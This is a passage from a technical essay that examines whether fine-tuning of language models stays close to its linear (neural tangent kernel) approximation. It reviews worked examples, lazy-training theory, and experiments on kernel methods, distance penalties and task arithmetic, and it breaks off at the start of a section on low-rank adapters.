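The argument's second premise is that a model's outputs respond almost linearly when its weights change slightly. Calculus guarantees this for any smooth function if the change is small enough, but how small it must be depends on the network and its current weights.

### The linear approximation and its error

Take a single output of a network, such as the score it gives to one possible next token, and write it as f(x; θ) for an input x and weights θ. The Jacobian J(x) is the list of this output's derivatives, one for each weight. The linear approximation is

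f(x; θ₀ + Δθ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + J(x)·Δθ,

with J(x) calculated at the starting weights θ₀. The last term multiplies each weight's change by its derivative and adds up the results.

The approximation would be exact if the derivatives stayed constant all the way from θ₀ to θ₀ + Δθ. Suppose instead that the Jacobian changes by at most β for each unit of distance that the weights travel, so that β limits the curvature. After a fraction s of the journey, the Jacobian has changed by at most βs‖Δθ‖. Adding up the errors along the way gives

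|error| ≤ ∫₀¹ βs‖Δθ‖² ds = β‖Δθ‖² / 2.

Halving the update therefore halves the predicted change in the output but divides the limit on the error by four. Awasthi and colleagues prove a version that averages over a population of inputs, where the mean squared error is at most β²‖Δθ‖⁴/3. Their proof does not assume that the network is infinitely wide or that its weights are random.

The linearized model is linear in the weights, but it can still be a very non-linear function of the input text, because J(x) usually depends on that text in a complicated way.

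### A product of two weights

A simple example is a model with two weights, a and b, and the output f = ab. Its derivative with respect to each weight equals the other weight. The curvature is the same everywhere, because raising one weight by 1 always raises the derivative with respect to the other by 1.

When the weights a and b are both 10, f = ab = 100. In the linear approximation, raising both weights by 0.05 raises f by 10 × 0.05 + 10 × 0.05 = 1, to 101. The true value is 10.05² = 101.0025.

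Now start from a = b = 0.1, where f = 0.01. The derivatives are only 0.1, so each weight has to move by 5. The forecast is 1.01, but the true value is 5.1² = 26.01.

A small change makes training mathematically simple when the Jacobian changes little relative to its starting size. Starting from 10, the derivatives rise by 0.5% during the step. Starting from 0.1, they grow to 51 times their initial value, so a forecast based on the old derivatives is useless.

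The length of the step cannot replace this test. When each weight increases by 0.05, the linear forecast misses about 0.25% of the true change in f if the weights start at a = b = 10, but 20% if they start at a = b = 0.1.

The relative norm, which divides the size of the step by the size of the weights, would separate these two cases, but the linear forecast can still be far off when the relative norm is small. If 100 weights all start at 1 and each rises by 1%, the relative norm is 1%, but the linear forecast for their product is 2 and the true value is about 2.70. Signals in a deep network also pass through many layers in sequence, though the comparison is loose because most language models have connections that skip around layers.

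Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, turned the test into a general criterion. Any model follows its linear approximation at the very beginning of training. They call training lazy if the two stay close until training stops. For a squared-error loss, this happens when

κ = ‖f₀ − y‖ × ‖D²f‖ / ‖J‖²

is much smaller than 1. Here f₀ stands for the starting outputs, y for the target outputs, and D²f for the second derivatives, which measure curvature. In the example, the distance to the target is 1, the curvature is 1 and ‖J‖² is a² + b². So κ is 1/200 = 0.005 from a = b = 10, and 1/0.02 = 50 from a = b = 0.1. These match the relative changes in the Jacobian. (The criterion is sufficient but not necessary: training can be lazy even when κ is large.)

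The shortest update that corrects an error of size ‖f₀ − y‖ has a length of about ‖f₀ − y‖ / ‖J‖, so the criterion is roughly

κ ≈ ‖Δθ‖ × ‖D²f‖ / ‖J‖.

Subtracting one checkpoint from another gives only the first factor. The other two, curvature and the size of the Jacobian, are properties of the network near its starting weights, so the sparsity, rank or norm of the difference can't determine them.

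The length of training also matters. For squared loss, Chizat and colleagues prove an upper bound on the gap between the real and linearized models. If each step is about as large as stability allows, the bound grows with the square of the number of steps. With κ at 0.005, it would be around 50% of the initial error after ten such steps. They also prove bounds that hold for training of any length, but these require stronger assumptions, including that the model has enough weights to fit any small change in its outputs on the training data.

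### What the approximation makes possible

Suppose a model takes one step of gradient descent on an example x′ with target y′, under squared loss. The weights change by −η(f(x′) − y′)J(x′), where η is the learning rate. By the linear approximation, the output on any other input x then changes by

−η K(x, x′)(f(x′) − y′), where K(x, x′) = J(x)·J(x′).

The function K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) introduced as a way to study training. K(x, x′) is large when the outputs on x and x′ depend on the same weights in the same direction. If K(x′, x′) is 2 and K(x, x′) is 0.5, training that raises the output on x′ by 1 also raises the output on x by 0.25. If K(x, x′) is 0, the output on x does not change.

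In the lazy regime, K hardly changes during training, and it becomes possible to write down the whole course of training in advance. For tiny steps under squared loss, Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, give the outputs on the training examples at time t as

f_t = y + e^(−ηKt)(f₀ − y).

In this formula, f₀ and y are lists with one entry per training example, and K is the matrix of kernel values for every pair of examples. The matrix exponential e^(−ηKt) is the identity at t = 0, which leaves the initial error f₀ − y unchanged, and it shrinks towards zero as t grows.

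Different parts of the error shrink at different speeds. Each eigenvector of K is a pattern of errors across the training examples, and a pattern with eigenvalue λ decays as e^(−ηλt), independently of the others. For 512 images of handwritten digits, Jacot and colleagues found that the three largest eigenvalues were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The first pattern, which is nearly the same error on every image, therefore decays about 42 times as fast as the second. Stopping training early leaves the slowest patterns mostly unlearned. This can help because those patterns are often the noisiest.

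The linear description also makes the optimization problem convex. Squared loss is a convex, or bowl-shaped, function of the outputs. If the outputs are linear in the weights, the loss is convex in the weights too, so there are no separate valleys where gradient descent could get stuck. For an ordinary network, the loss as a function of the weights can have many valleys and saddle points, and the result of training can depend on the path gradient descent takes.

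A large model has far more weights than a typical fine-tuning set has examples, so many different updates fit the data equally well. Starting from a = b = 10, the changes (0.1, 0), (1, −0.9) and (0.05, 0.05) all raise the linear forecast for ab by 1. Gradient descent picks (0.05, 0.05), because it can only move along combinations of the training examples' Jacobians, and the solution of that kind is the shortest one. In general, if the kernel table is invertible, training ends at

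Δθ = Jᵀ K⁻¹ (y − f₀),

where J now stacks the Jacobians of all the training examples. The starting weights and the data determine this update completely.

The same calculation gives the output on an input x that was not in the training data:

f(x) after training = f₀(x) + K(x, X) K⁻¹ (y − f₀),

where K(x, X) lists the kernel values between x and each training example. Someone who could compute these values would know the side effects of a fine-tuning run on any chosen input before doing the run.

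A language model's kernel takes a lot of compute to calculate. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 100,000 outputs at each position, so the kernel for a single pair of positions has 10 billion entries. Malladi and colleagues keep the kernel small by scoring only the few words that serve as answers to a classification task, such as "great" and "terrible" for film reviews.

The closed form also relies on the squared loss. Developers usually train language models with cross-entropy, which penalizes low probability on the correct token and keeps pushing that token's score up indefinitely. Lee and colleagues found that under cross-entropy, the gap between a network and its linear approximation could grow much larger late in training if the two had already diverged. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training text, so there is no fixed list y to put in the formula.

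The choice of optimizer also changes the kernel. For early training with Adam, Malladi and colleagues derive a replacement kernel that uses only the signs of the derivatives. They cite other work that found no kernel can describe Adam training in general when batches are large.

### Width, scale and parameterization

Jacot and colleagues proved that training becomes exactly lazy in an idealized network with random starting weights and infinitely wide layers. In that limit, the kernel depends only on the network's depth, its non-linearity and the spread of its starting weights, and it stays constant throughout training.

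A sum of many products shows how this can happen. Let

f = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / √n,

with every weight starting at +1 or −1 at random. If n is 10,000, raising f by 1 takes a change of only 0.005 in each weight, because 20,000 weights share the work. Each derivative changes by 0.5%, and κ is 0.005, the same as for the single product at a = b = 10. Making n larger reduces κ further, in proportion to 1/√n.

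Dividing the sum by n instead of √n removes the effect. Each derivative is then so small that every weight has to move by 0.5, half its starting size, and κ is 0.5 no matter how many products are in the sum. Width therefore produces laziness only with a suitable scaling.

Lee and colleagues tested how well the theory fits networks of finite width. They proved that, below a certain learning rate, the gap between a network of width n and its linear approximation shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n as n grows. They also trained several kinds of networks, including one with five hidden layers of 2,048 units on 256 images and a wide residual network on all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard image collection. The linear approximation predicted the course of training well, though its error fell as the networks got wider and rose as the dataset got larger. All of these networks started from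 random weights, so the experiments give no direct evidence about fine-tuning.

Chizat and colleagues argue that laziness has little to do with neural networks in particular. Almost any model becomes lazy if its output is multiplied by a large enough factor α while its starting output stays near zero, because κ then falls as 1/α. Larger starting weights can also make a model lazy. In the two-weight example, raising both starting weights from 0.1 to 10 multiplies their product by 10,000 and reduces κ by the same factor, from 50 to 0.005.

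*On the linearity of large non-linear models* (2020) disputes this explanation. It proves that the kernel is constant if and only if the model is linear in its weights, and it does not attribute the move towards linearity to a choice of scaling. Nor does it attribute the move to width alone, since some infinitely wide networks never become linear. Under either explanation, a large number of weights does not guarantee lazy training.

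Two models can compute the same output but differ in laziness, so the output alone doesn't show how lazy a model is. The weights a = 100 and b = 1 also give f = 100, but raising f by 1 now takes a change of about 0.01 in b and almost none in a. Here κ is about 0.0001, one fiftieth of its value at a = b = 10.

Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, classified the ways of scaling a fully connected network's starting weights and learning rates as its width grows. They excluded scalings under which the network's outputs blow up or never change. In the infinite-width limit, each remaining scaling leads either to training with a fixed kernel or to hidden features that change during training, but not both. With the NTK scaling, each hidden unit's activity changes by an amount proportional to 1/√n, where n is the width, so the change vanishes in the limit. With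 their maximal update parametrization, the change stays about the same size at any width.

### Why fixed features are a poor account of pretraining

If pretraining were lazy in this sense, it would leave a network's hidden features essentially as random as they were at the start. Yang and Hu illustrate this using Word2Vec, an early method that learns a vector for each word from large amounts of text. The vectors for American cities and states separated into two groups in the feature-learning limit but remained essentially random in the fixed-kernel limit. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) recounts that the kernel limit also scored close to zero on word analogies.

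They also prove that pretraining in the kernel limit gives no advantage over random weights if fine-tuning starts with a new output layer, even if it updates every layer. This is hard to reconcile with the usefulness of pretrained models. The proof doesn't apply directly to most post-training of language models, which keeps the output layer. But the kernel limit also performed far worse than the feature-learning limit in an image-recognition test that kept the output layer.

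Chizat and colleagues made ordinary image networks lazy by multiplying their outputs by 10 million. On CIFAR-10, one wide network's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 61.7%, and another's fell from 91.0% to 56.7%. Both lazy networks did worse than linear methods that used features fixed in advance, which had reached 82.3% and 84.2% in earlier work.

These results are weaker evidence against fixed features than they appear, because the two lazy networks failed to fit even their training data, classifying only 61.0% and 55.0% of the training images correctly. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to poor conditioning, which makes some patterns of error decay too slowly for training to remove them. Sernau (2024), in *Infinite Width Models That Work*, argues that missing feature learning does not explain the weak results of kernel models, because an infinitely wide network has infinitely many frozen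 features and can select the useful ones. In Sernau's experiments, kernel models did worse than finite networks even when the finite networks could not learn features either, and a new limit based on an optimizer like Adam closed the gap. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* contests the premise that features stay fixed in the lazy regime and proposes a definition under which they change.

So low accuracy alone is weak evidence against fixed features. The argument from transfer is better. Selecting from random features may solve one task without making the next one easier, and developers pretrain language models largely to make later tasks easier.

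### Starting from pretrained weights

The transfer argument is about features that stay random, but we can instead calculate the Jacobian and the kernel at the pretrained weights. Two prompts that the pretrained model processes in similar ways can then have a large kernel value even if they share few words. Fixed features are much less of a limitation if they are already good. Malladi and colleagues cite an image recognition study by Wei and colleagues, in which a kernel calculated at pretrained weights came within 6 percentage points of the accuracy of fine-tuning.

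Malladi and colleagues call training from an arbitrary starting point lazy if each step changes the outputs almost linearly and the Jacobian stays close to its value before training. Small enough steps always meet the first condition. The second is harder to meet because many small steps can add up to a large change in the Jacobian.

A pretrained start could also help by reducing the first factor in κ, the distance between the starting outputs and the targets, because the model may already give nearly the right answers. Malladi and colleagues build their theory on this idea. They call a task "natural" if the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's outputs shrinks to zero as the pretrained model gets wider. A suitable prompt can make a task natural by turning it into a fill-in-the-blank problem like those used in pretraining. Adding a new output layer with random weights doesn't have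 this effect, because even a very wide model would then start with random answers. The argument gives less support for linearity when post-training has to change the model's outputs more.

Being close to the targets on average may not be enough. Awasthi and colleagues' conditions for lazy fine-tuning compare the initial error with the smallest singular value of the training examples' stacked Jacobian, which is small when two examples have nearly the same Jacobian. Suppose a model has two weights and the Jacobians of two prompts are (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1). Raising both outputs by 1 takes an update of (1, 0). Raising the first by 1 and lowering the second by 1 takes an update of (0, 10), which is ten times as long. Safety training may well contain cases like this, since it often has to teach a model to refuse one request and grant another that looks very similar.

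Pretraining may also leave only some parts of a network in a lazy state. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* analyses diagonal linear networks, in which each input's coefficient is built from products of two weights, much like ab. Pretraining gives larger weights to the inputs that its task relied on. According to the paper's formulas, fine-tuning is closer to lazy for those inputs, as it was from a = b = 10, and closer to feature learning for inputs that the pretraining task did not use.

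The outcome also depends on the size of each layer's weights before pretraining. In these networks, the relative size of the two layers' initial weights does not change the function learned in pretraining, but it changes the hidden weights and therefore what the network learns in fine-tuning. So two models with identical outputs after pretraining can fine-tune in different regimes. Initial weight sizes also affected how well fine-tuned image networks and small transformers, the type of network behind language models, performed on new examples. Neither a small update nor good performance before fine-tuning can establish that the linear approximation holds for a large language model, so researchers have to test it on that model.

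## Do language models fine-tune in the lazy regime?

Researchers test for linearity in two ways, and the results can disagree. In post-hoc linearization, they fine-tune a model as usual, put the resulting update into the linear approximation, and check whether the approximation performs like the fine-tuned model. They can also train the linear approximation itself, for example by solving the kernel formula, and compare its accuracy with that of fine-tuning. If the accuracies are similar, the pretrained derivatives are enough to solve the task, but ordinary fine-tuning may still have found a different solution. Only post-hoc linearization tests ordinary fine-tuning directly.

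### Fourteen classification tasks

Malladi and colleagues ran both tests on 14 language tasks, in what was probably the first systematic study of the question. They used RoBERTa-base, an old model pretrained to fill in blanked-out words rather than to continue a text. It has about 125 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. The training sets were also tiny, with 16 or 64 examples per label, and the researchers drew five random samples for each task.

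All 14 tasks are classification tasks. Eight involve single sentences (for example, deciding whether a review is positive), and six involve pairs (for example, deciding whether one sentence follows from another). The table gives the average accuracy on ten of them, with 64 examples per label and plain gradient descent.

| Task | What the model decides | Fine-tuning | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Whether a film review is positive | 89.7% | 89.2% |
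| MR | Whether a film review is positive | 85.6% | 86.4% |
| CR | Whether a product review is positive | 94.3% | 93.7% |
| Subj | Whether a sentence is subjective | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| AG News | The topic of a news article | 86.8% | 85.6% |
| RTE | Whether one sentence follows from another | 68.9% | 66.5% |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence answers a question | 72.8% | 67.3% |
| MNLI | Whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another | 68.7% | 60.4% |
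| SNLI | The same as MNLI | 77.3% | 65.5% |
| TREC | What kind of answer a question asks for | 93.2% | 77.8% |

On sentiment tasks, the kernel performs almost as well as fine-tuning and sometimes better, perhaps because it can give less weight to unusual training examples. It does much worse on SNLI and TREC.

More data did not generally help the kernel catch up with fine-tuning. When the number of examples per label rose from 16 to 64, the kernel fell further behind on five of the six sentence-pair tasks, and on SNLI the gap grew from 7.9 to 11.8 points. Some of these differences could be noise, since results vary by 2 or 3 points between samples, but post-training usually involves far more than 64 examples per label.

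Malladi and colleagues set three thresholds by hand to decide whether fine-tuning was lazy. The kernel had to reach 90% of the fine-tuned model's performance, the post-hoc linear approximation had to recover at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the average relative distance between the kernel's entries before and after fine-tuning had to be below 2. The kernel consistently solved 12 of the 14 tasks by their count, and 8 of the 14 consistently met all three thresholds.

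These thresholds are loose, since an approximation can lose nearly half of the improvement and still pass. An approximation can also score well on accuracy when its outputs are far off, because accuracy depends only on which label gets the highest score. In the two-weight model that starts from a = b = 0.1, the linear forecast was 1.01 and the true output was 26.01. If a positive output meant "positive review", that forecast would count as correct.

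### Why the prompt matters

Malladi and colleagues also compared two ways of turning a language model into a classifier: adding a new output layer, and adding a prompt such as "It was ___" after a review. On tasks where the kernel trailed fine-tuning by only 3 points with a prompt, it trailed by up to 16 points with a new output layer. More training data improved the kernel's performance without a prompt, but it still did worse than with one.

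This fits the theory that Malladi and colleagues propose. Their theorem says that fine-tuning with a prompt becomes lazy as the network gets wider if four conditions hold:

- The task is natural, meaning that an infinitely wide pretrained model would already solve it with that prompt.
- The network's outputs do not blow up as its width grows.
- Fine-tuning can still change those outputs.
- The network belongs to a broad mathematical class that includes transformers.

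The first condition is the most important, and labelling film reviews plausibly meets it, because the pretrained model can nearly do this already. The theorem concerns a limit, so it does not specify how wide a real model has to be.

Malladi and colleagues suggest a check that takes little compute and no fine-tuning. It tests whether the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs is smaller in the wider of two pretrained models. Passing this check is necessary but not sufficient for a task to be natural.

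### A kernel for Adam

The sign-based kernel that Malladi and colleagues derived for Adam relies on an approximation. Early in training with a small learning rate, Adam divides each entry of the gradient by roughly its own size, which leaves only the sign. The kernel then becomes

K(x, x′) = J(x) · sign(J(x′)),

where x′ is the training example and x is the input whose output we want to predict.

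Unlike the ordinary kernel, this one is not symmetric. If J(x) is (3, 0.1) and J(x′) is (1, 1), then K(x, x′) is 3.1 but K(x′, x) is 2, so training on x′ changes the output on x more than training on x changes the output on x′.

The kernel's asymmetry makes its formula awkward to solve, so Malladi and colleagues also tried a symmetric version that takes the signs of both Jacobians. The two gave similar results on most tasks. On TREC with 64 examples per label, however, the symmetric kernel reached 82.0%, while the asymmetric kernel, which is the correct one according to the theory, reached only 21.0%. Fine-tuning with Adam reached 92.6%. Malladi and colleagues suspect that the asymmetric kernel's low score came from the unusual method they used to solve the asymmetric problem.

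When Malladi and colleagues used a prompt, Adam and plain gradient descent gave accuracies within 4 points of each other, so the choice of optimizer may matter little on tasks this simple. They say it is unclear how well the sign-based kernel describes longer runs.

### Where the kernel description failed

Fine-tuning consistently failed to show lazy training on five tasks: TREC, MNLI, SNLI, QNLI and MPQA (classifying whether a short phrase expresses a positive opinion). Malladi and colleagues attribute this to the prompts. The TREC prompt is only a blank and a colon, which gives the model little information about the task. In MNLI and SNLI, putting "Maybe" between the two sentences makes the text ungrammatical. Many MPQA examples are only one or two words long, so a prompt written to follow a full sentence fits them badly.

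The prompts probably matter, but the results on sentence pairs do not fit the theory well. The kernel did poorly on MNLI and SNLI, where the pretrained model was already much better than chance, and did better on QNLI and RTE, where the pretrained model was close to chance. If laziness came from starting near the right answers, we would expect the kernel to do better on MNLI and SNLI. RTE and QNLI also use the same template and answer words. Malladi and colleagues acknowledge that they do not understand how fine-tuning works on these tasks.

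The count of eight tasks is rough. For example, RTE is not on the list of consistent failures, yet none of its five samples passed the linearity test with Adam and 16 examples per label.

The AG News result is a bigger problem for using the theory in practice. The kernel solved this task well, but fine-tuning with Adam was not linear. Malladi and colleagues attribute this to their learning rate, which they chose for the best accuracy and which was large enough to take training out of the lazy regime. A smaller learning rate could apparently have solved the task too. Developers tune learning rates for performance, so they may not end up with a linear solution even when a good one exists.

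### Do the features stay fixed?

The kernel changed little enough to count as fixed on nearly every task, including tasks where the linear approximation failed. With plain gradient descent and 64 examples per label, all five samples of MNLI, SNLI and QNLI passed this test for fixed features but failed the test for linearity.

The threshold may be too loose. The linear approximation would be exact if the derivatives stayed constant, but an entry can nearly triple before its relative distance reaches 2, if that distance is the size of the change divided by the starting value.

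The kernel can also miss changes in the derivatives because it contains only their inner products, so a stable kernel is weaker evidence for lazy training than it looks. Suppose training rotates the Jacobians at two inputs from (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Their inner products stay the same, so the kernel does too. But a parameter update of (1, 0), which used to raise the output on the first input by 1, now has no effect on that output.

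Minder and colleagues used a crosscoder to find chat-specific concepts in Gemma 2 2B, which also suggests that features can change in post-training. This evidence is indirect because a crosscoder does not measure the Jacobian.

### Forcing fine-tuning to be linear

The penalty that Rahimi Afzal and colleagues use to keep fine-tuning near the pretrained weights is an extra term in the training loss:

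loss + (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖².

A larger λ pulls the weights back towards θ₀ more strongly. The version used in the experiments switches the penalty off whenever moving away from θ₀ still reduces the loss.

For squared loss, let r₀ be the size of the initial error and L a limit on how fast the outputs change as the weights move. If the penalty is always on, the distance travelled after training time t satisfies

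‖θₜ − θ₀‖ ≤ 2Lr₀ (1 − e^(−λt)) / λ.

The distance can never exceed 2Lr₀/λ, however long training lasts. Without the penalty, the limit is 2Lr₀t, which grows forever.

Their main theorem limits the gap between the outputs of the penalized network and those of its linear approximation. With β as the limit on curvature, it says

gap ≤ 2L²r₀ (4βr₀/λ + 1) (t − (1 − e^(−λt))/λ).

This limit keeps growing even though the weights stay within a fixed distance of where they started. As λ approaches zero, it becomes 4βL²r₀²t², so doubling the training time quadruples it. With a penalty, it still grows, but eventually only in proportion to t.

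The "+ 1" in the formula keeps the limit on the gap positive even when the network is exactly linear, where β is 0 and there should be no gap. This happens because the proof applies the penalty to the network but not to the linear model. A strong penalty keeps the network near its starting point while the linear model keeps learning, so the two diverge for a reason unrelated to curvature.

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues tried different penalties while fine-tuning low-rank adapters on RoBERTa-base. These are their results for the SST-2 film reviews:

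| Penalty λ | Distance moved by the weights | Gap to the linear model's outputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.519 | 2.791 | 91.6% |
| 0.1 | 1.589 | 3.397 | 92.4% |
| 1 | 0.520 | 3.217 | 92.8% |
| 5 | 0.369 | 2.635 | 91.5% |
| 10 | 0.336 | 2.303 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 0.292 | 1.712 | 89.3% |

They conclude that a stronger penalty reduces both the distance and the gap. The distance does fall with each increase in the penalty, but the gap rises at first. With λ at 1, the weights move only about a fifth as far as they do without a penalty, yet the gap is 15% larger. These numbers come from a single snapshot of training, so some of the pattern may be noise. Still, this is a real example of a much smaller update to a language model failing to bring its outputs closer to the linear model's.

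The gap also seems large. The KL divergence between the two models' predictions on SST-2 was 0.54 without a penalty and 0.43 with λ = 10. If these are averages per example, computed with natural logarithms, both exceed the divergence of 0.37 between a model that answers "yes" half the time and one that answers "yes" 90% of the time.

*Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* is therefore a broader title than the results support. According to its appendix, the analysis applies only to fine-tuning with the explicit penalty, and the paper leaves ordinary fine-tuning to future work. The paper does offer a way to impose some linearity. Accuracy hardly changed for penalties up to 10, so the method is realistic on these tasks, but at that strength the gap on SST-2 had shrunk by only 17%.

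### Predicting performance from the kernel

To predict how well adapters would perform, Rahimi Afzal and colleagues computed the kernel for 32 random training examples. They then added 0.0001 to its largest and smallest eigenvalues and divided the largest by the smallest to get the condition number. A high condition number means the model learns some patterns much faster than others. The calculation took 245 seconds for the Yelp restaurant reviews, while fine-tuning took almost 13 hours.

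When they trained the same parts of the network on four datasets, a lower condition number went with higher accuracy:

| Dataset | Condition number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 2,320 | 73.25% |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 451 | 83.60% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 39 | 88.23% |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 9.6 | 89.49% |

The order is perfect, but with only four datasets, this would happen by chance one time in 24. If we rank the datasets by loss on new examples instead of accuracy, Yelp and IMDb change places. The condition number may also reflect little more than task difficulty.

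A developer would more often want to compare ways of training on one dataset, and the number was less useful for that. On IMDb, it ranged from 9.6 to 5,899 depending on which weights were trainable, while accuracy stayed between 89.49% and 89.56%. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues respond that such comparisons are unfair when the type or number of trainable weights differs, because the constant they add to the eigenvalues should then change too.

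They found a similar pattern across datasets for GPT-2 and OPT-125M, two small models that generate text. In GPT-2, the order was again perfect over three datasets. In OPT-125M, IMDb had the lowest condition number (210) and 70.0% accuracy, while Yelp had a condition number of 310 and 82.1% accuracy. These tests used both models as classifiers, so the results do not cover text generation.

The theorem behind the method supports it only loosely. It places the training error between a lower limit that depends on the largest eigenvalue and an upper limit that depends on the smallest. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues report that the smallest eigenvalue is almost always close to zero. In that case, the upper limit is about the error of a model that outputs zero for every example, which rules out very little. A higher condition number then means a larger top eigenvalue, which only lowers the theorem's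 lower limit. The link between high condition numbers and poor accuracy is an experimental finding, and it could hold even if fine-tuning is not linear.

### Adding and subtracting updates

If a model's outputs are linear in its weights, the effects of separate updates add up. Merging models by adding their updates often works as if this were the case. Subtracting an update can also make a model worse at one task while leaving its other abilities mostly intact. Researchers call adding and subtracting updates in this way task arithmetic.

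Wortsman and colleagues suggested that task arithmetic works because fine-tuning is linear. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) tested this on eight image classification tasks, using three versions of CLIP, a model that relates images to text. CLIP is not a language model, but these versions process images with transformers.

"Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space" applied post-hoc linearization to three fine-tuned CLIP models, and accuracy on single tasks fell substantially in all three. It also added together the updates for all eight tasks. For the ViT-B/32 model, average accuracy rose from 48.4% before fine-tuning to 71.4% with the combined updates, but only to 57.1% when the linear approximation used the same updates. The paper concludes that CLIP does not fine-tune in the linear regime, and that task arithmetic uses the non-linear part of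 the network.

Some of the apparent disagreement between the two papers comes from their different standards for "linear". Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues report combined accuracy both directly and as a share of single-task accuracy, so dividing the first by the second gives a rough average for single tasks. For ViT-B/32, that average is about 93% after ordinary fine-tuning and 70% for the post-hoc approximation. The approximation kept about 47% of the improvement from fine-tuning for ViT-B/32, and roughly 54% and 61% for the other two CLIP models. Two of the three models would therefore have passed the 50% threshold for linearity that Malladi and colleagues used for language tasks.

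Training the linear approximation directly worked much better than post-hoc linearization. With ViT-B/32, it reached roughly 90% accuracy on single tasks, close to the 93% from ordinary fine-tuning. Its updates also combined better, averaging 76.5% across all eight tasks. So CLIP's pretrained derivatives can support a strong linear solution, but ordinary fine-tuning finds a different solution, as it did on AG News.

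Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues argue that task arithmetic needs weight disentanglement rather than linearity, meaning that each update changes the outputs only on inputs from its own task. Suppose a model's output is a² on pictures of cars and b² on pictures of digits, and both weights start at 1. Raising a by 1 raises the output on cars from 1 to 4, while a linear approximation gives 3. Raising b as well doesn't change the output on cars, so the two updates combine without interfering even though the model isn't linear in its weights.

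Updates can also interfere in a model that is exactly linear in its parameters. Suppose the parameters are a and b, and the model outputs a + b on cars and b on digits. Raising b to fit digits also changes the output on cars. So whether task arithmetic succeeds or fails from interference is poor evidence about whether fine-tuning is linear.

Pretraining seems to produce disentanglement, since Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found none in networks with random weights. Keeping the updates small also limits interference, although it doesn't make the model linear. The CLIP model in their study showed little interference close to the pretrained weights and much more when the updates were scaled beyond their original size.

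*Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary and linearized training by adding together eight CLIP updates from each at full strength. In ViT-B/32, the ordinary updates reduced average accuracy from the pretrained model's 48.4% to 32.0%, while the linearized updates raised it to 76.7%. Scaling down the ordinary updates raised their accuracy to 73.5%. Each ordinary update worked well alone, so their full-strength sum must have moved the model to a region where their separate effects no longer held.

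They also tested T5-base, a language model that produces its answers as text, on six tasks about how pairs of sentences relate. With the best scaling, the combined model averaged 75.7% accuracy after ordinary training and 76.9% after linearized training. That difference is 1.2 points, compared with 5.3 for ViT-B/32. Fine-tuning might be closer to linear in T5-base, but similar accuracy does not establish that, because two different solutions can score about the same.

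In linearized training, an update Δθ made for one task changes the model's output on another task's input x by J(x)·Δθ, which is easy to calculate. Porrello and colleagues penalized this change, using a compressed summary of the Jacobians so that they did not need the other tasks' data. Accuracy rose to 86.0% for ViT-B/32 and 78.7% for T5-base. This is an advantage of a linear description, but in their measurements linearized training used 11.5 gigabytes of memory, compared with 8.5 for ordinary training.

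For ordinary training, they combined the penalty with a method that fine-tunes only the attention layers, because earlier work had found this to be approximately linear. Their own results give some reason to doubt that it is. Without the penalty, adding eight attention-only updates to ViT-B/32 at full strength gave 22.5%, even worse than when every layer was updated. Interference between the updates could explain this by itself, since it can affect a linear model too, but the linearized updates did far better.

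Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, offer a theory of why task arithmetic works. They prove that updates for different tasks do not interfere if the tasks rely on separate internal features, but acknowledge that real tasks often share features. Their proofs assume the linear approximation, so the proofs are not evidence for it. They illustrate the theory with a CLIP model from the family that failed Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues' post-hoc test.

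### Where linearity holds

| Setting | Is fine-tuning linear? |
|---|---|
| Sentiment classification with a good prompt and few examples, on RoBERTa-base | Roughly. The linear approximation recovers at least half of the improvement. |
| Entailment and question types, on the same model | Often not, even with few examples. |
| Adapters with a distance penalty, on the same model | Closer to linear under the strongest penalties, which cost some accuracy. |
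| Image classification with CLIP | No, though the approximation still captures around half of the improvement. |
| Sentence-pair tasks with T5-base | Unclear. Linearized training works well, but that does not test ordinary training. |
| Long answers, preference optimization and reinforcement learning | The experiments above do not cover these. |

The best evidence for linearity comes from short classification tasks on one small model, and even there linearity depends on the task, the prompt and the learning rate. This evidence is too narrow to support Simon and colleagues' claim that language model fine-tuning in general is nearly linear.

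A linear approximation that labels film reviews correctly could still fail to predict a long answer, because small errors can add up. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. If the approximation is off by 0.01 for each token's log-probability, always in the same direction, the error over 500 tokens is 5, and the predicted probability of the whole response is wrong by a factor of about 148. DPO compares the log-probabilities of whole responses, so this kind of error would enter its training signal directly. When a model generates text, one token that differs from the prediction can also change everything that follows.

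Post-hoc linearization could test this directly. Researchers could take an open chat model and its base model, put the difference between their weights into the linear approximation, and compare the predicted log-probabilities with the real ones, token by token, on long responses. Repeating this with checkpoints from SFT, DPO and RLVR would show whether the smaller updates from reinforcement learning are also more linear. They may not be, since on SST-2 the gap grew even though the weights moved a fifth as far.

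## Why do low-rank adapters work, and what does their success show?

Developers can also keep an update small by letting training adjust only a few numbers. Low-rank adapters do this, and on many tasks they work as well as training every weight. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained 13 numbers in a model with more than 7 billion weights and reported 91% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Whether an update of 13 numbers is easier to theorize than one of 7 billion depends partly on what the 13 numbers act on.

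### How an adapter works

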